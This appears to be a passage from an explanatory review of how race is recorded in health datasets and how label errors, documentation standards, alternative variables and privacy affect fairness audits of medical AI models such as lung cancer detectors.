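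*Recommendations to improve race identification in health records*, a review of proposed solutions, favours common race categories because they make databases comparable and reduce data cleaning. Government agencies, health systems and software vendors would have to coordinate the change, which could be expensive, and the American federal categories are disputed. Common categories also wouldn't prevent clerks from recording a patient's race incorrectly.

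### Disclosing where the labels came from

Tsalidis and colleagues also want developers of medical AI to vouch for the quality of their race data. A notice on the software would name the source of the data and describe how staff recorded patients' race. Developers who did not know this would have to state that they could not vouch for the data. They would also disclose any missing values that they or others had filled in by statistical inference. Tsalidis and colleagues expect that many developers will be unable to vouch for their data at first, but predict that buyers will come to value products with well-documented data.

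Disclosing how labels were collected helps a buyer judge how far to trust an audit, but it does not correct the labels. It can also mislead, because a developer could truthfully write that a hospital's policy is to ask patients their race even if its clerks often guess. A stronger warranty would give an error rate, such as the share of labels that did not match patients' own answers when researchers asked a random sample of 200.

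### Documenting a dataset

Mickel designed CIRCSheets, a questionnaire with 25 questions about racial categories, for developers of datasets and models. The questions cover who assigned the categories, why the developers chose them, which people the categories might hide and whether they make sense in other countries. Developers also describe their own cultural background and whom they consulted. Mickel completed a sheet for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and many of the answers were "unclear" or "unknown", including who had decided each defendant's race. It would help an auditor to know this before comparing groups. Mickel warns that the sheets lose much of their value if developers treat them as one more checklist.

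*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations, called STANDING Together, that cover more than race. They drew on input from more than 350 people from 58 countries. Eighteen are for dataset creators, who should explain who reported each personal characteristic and how it was recoded, keep the original values where possible, and give the proportions recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say". The other 11 are for data users, who should choose in advance which groups to test, report the uncertainty in each result, and then look for other groups that a model serves badly.

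A short sheet for the NLST, using questions of both kinds, might look like this:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who decided each person's race? | In the larger of the trial's two studies, usually the participant, on a paper form. A spouse could fill it in, and the released background data do not show who did |
| What could people choose? | One or more of five races, with a separate question on Hispanic origin. There was no "other" box |
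| How did the trial change the answers? | It merged all combinations of races into "More than one race" |
| How many answers are missing? | In the lung cancer audit, 22 of 5,911 scans (0.4%) fall into none of the six race categories. Overlapping codes obscure the reasons |
| Whom do the categories hide? | Middle Eastern participants, who count as White; people who are Black and another race; separate Asian backgrounds |
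| Where might the categories mislead? | Outside the US, where "Black" and "Asian" can describe different people |
| What is unknown? | How many participants would give a different answer if asked again |

The sheet would keep an auditor from assuming that the White group is entirely European, but the auditor still could not separate the people the trial had grouped together.

Few health datasets come with such a document. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared five established templates, not including CIRCSheets, with the STANDING Together recommendations for dataset creators, which it divided into 51 pieces of information. The closest template, Healthsheet, covered 29, and 13 appeared in none of the five. The researchers found 260 completed documents, of which only 18 described health data. This count excludes information published in other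 forms, such as the NLST's questionnaires and data dictionary.

Many datasets omit race. Dulaney and Virostko (2024), in *Disparities in the Demographic Composition of The Cancer Imaging Archive*, examined a public archive that includes the NLST. Only 54 of its 179 human studies (30%) reported participants' race, and 44 (25%) reported ethnicity. Many of the studies had NIH funding, so some researchers probably collected this information for their enrolment reports but did not upload it. More recent studies were more likely to provide this information.

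Public documents on medical devices contain even less. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 AI devices authorised by the FDA up to 2023, which found race or ethnicity in 3.6% of the public summaries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic characteristics of any kind for 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity reported for 26 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (15.5%). This suggests that reporting has improved, although the reviewers may have counted differently.

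Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials instead. They found trials for 34 devices, but only three trials reported results by race or ethnicity. None of these counts shows how many manufacturers explained who recorded the patients' race, but that number is probably even smaller.

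### Other ways to group patients

Sometimes the best improvement is a different variable. The main alternatives to race suit different questions:

| Variable | A question it answers better than race | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Measured skin tone | Does a device that shines light through the skin give wrong readings on dark skin? | Does a CT model miss more cancers among Black patients? |
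| Genetic ancestry | Does a drug-dosing model fail people whose ancestry makes a relevant gene variant more likely? | Does unequal treatment at work or in clinics contribute to a model's errors? |
| Income or neighbourhood deprivation | Does a model raise more false alarms among people who can least afford further tests? | Does it work equally well for Black and White patients with the same income? |
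| Preferred language | Does a model fail patients who cannot follow instructions in English? | Does it fail Black patients whose first language is English? |
| Groups found from the model's errors | Which patients does the model fail that nobody thought to check? | Is the model equally sensitive for Black and White patients overall? |

*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) argues that auditors rely too heavily on the categories in discrimination law. It reviews 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 49 grouped people by sex and 47 by race or ethnicity, but only 14 used socioeconomic factors. None considered disability or limited English.

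The researchers also asked patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care, and identified 11 groups that might be at risk. One tool predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Interviewees worried that patients with limited English might misunderstand their medication instructions and be readmitted for a reason the model could not detect. Another tool flags unnecessary blood tests. A clinician worried about patients taking blood thinners, who may need monitoring even when their recent results look stable.

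Most of these were concerns rather than measured gaps. Mahamadou and colleagues have firmer evidence from a test of an FDA-cleared breast cancer screening system. The system performed fairly across race, ethnicity and age, but worse for some groups defined by their images or pathology. An audit by demographic group alone would have missed this problem. The lung cancer audit also supports their case, since its most consistent differences were by education.

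Social variables can improve a model as well as an audit. Were and colleagues cite a study in which predictions of hospital deaths among Black patients improved when researchers added location, income, wealth, language and education. They suggest asking whether such variables could supplement or replace race in a model. Including race can harm patients. For example, a long-used formula for kidney function included a correction for race that overestimated kidney function in Black patients and delayed their referral to specialists.

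An audit can still use race after it has been removed from a model. Sybil and Venkadesh21 do not take race as an input, but an auditor needs it to compare their errors across racial groups. Mickel makes the same point about audits in general.

Suppose a model catches 70% of cancers among White patients and 50% among Black patients. Suppose also that a town's rich and poor areas each have equal numbers of Black and White patients with cancer. An audit by area would find that the model catches 60% of cancers in both areas and would miss the 20-point racial gap.

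Mahamadou and colleagues do not propose dropping protected categories, and one of their examples shows why auditors need both kinds of variable. Improving a breast cancer model's performance on dense breasts reduced its disparities for Black patients. Developers could fix the model's weakness on dense breasts, but researchers needed patients' race to see that the fix had narrowed the racial gap.

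Searching for groups in a model's errors can find problems that nobody expected. Alderman and colleagues list clustering, which automatically groups similar patients, as one way to do this. The search can also produce many false findings. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, an auditor can form 760 groups from pairs of facts, such as men with emphysema or women without it. Even if the model worked equally well for everyone, about 38 of those groups would have error rates significantly different from other patients' at the .05 level. The auditor would need to test any apparent difference on new patients.

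Collecting new variables costs money and may expose private information. Mahamadou and colleagues therefore recommend collecting only those that patients and clinicians consider most important for a particular tool.

### Reporting a gap under several error rates

An auditor who cannot correct the labels can still report how much the result depends on them. The table below shows this dependence for Venkadesh21's sensitivity at the threshold where Gaur and colleagues found a racial gap. It assumes that everyone is either Black or White and that each scan comes from a different person.

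| Assumption about recorded race | Sensitivity, Black | Sensitivity, White | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label is correct | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) |
| 4% of scans recorded as Black come from White participants | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.50) |
| The labels are as inaccurate as those at the primary care clinics | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 (0.15 to 0.64) |
| 5 flagged scans recorded as White come from Black participants | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.20 (0.03 to 0.38) |
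| 25 flagged scans recorded as White come from Black participants | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 (−0.14 to 0.13) |

The rows for 4% and for the clinics assume that label errors are unrelated to the model's output. Such errors shrink the measured gap, so correcting for them makes the gap larger. The clinics' records failed to identify about three in ten Black patients as Black. The NLST's labels are probably much more accurate, because most participants reported their own race.

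The last two rows cover errors in recorded race that would make the model look worse for Black participants than it is. For the gap to disappear, about 25 of the 366 flagged cancer scans recorded as White would have to come from Black participants, with no such errors among the missed cancers. Nearly half of the Black participants' 53 cancer scans would then have the wrong race recorded. This is very unlikely, since the trial recorded race years before anyone ran the model.

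Under the auditors' overlap rule, about five errors of this kind would be enough to overturn their verdict, even though the gap would still be about 20 points.

The intervals in the table reflect the small number of scans but not any uncertainty in the assumed error rates. An auditor should therefore choose the rates before seeing the results and explain where those rates came from. Otherwise the auditor could easily pick rates that produce a preferred answer.

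Replacing assumptions with measurements takes many interviews. If five of the 366 flagged scans recorded as White came from Black participants, an auditor who asked a random 100 of those 366 people their race would have a one in five chance of finding no errors. The auditor would also need a way to contact the participants.

More detailed labels also make people easier to identify. The audit's data contain only one cancer scan from a Native Hawaiian participant, whose race, age and height together might reveal who they are. Alderman and colleagues recommend publishing totals where releasing individual data could identify or endanger people. But an auditor could not calculate a model's sensitivity for Native Hawaiian participants from their total number, because it does not show which scans are theirs.

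Mahamadou and colleagues suggest keeping the data in place and sharing only results, or protecting individuals with differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results. The noise distorts figures for small groups the most. If it changed the number of detected cancers by three in each group, Venkadesh21's measured sensitivity would move by 11 percentage points for Black participants but by only 0.6 points for White participants. An approved auditor working on the data holder's computers could use the exact numbers, but outsiders could not check the results.
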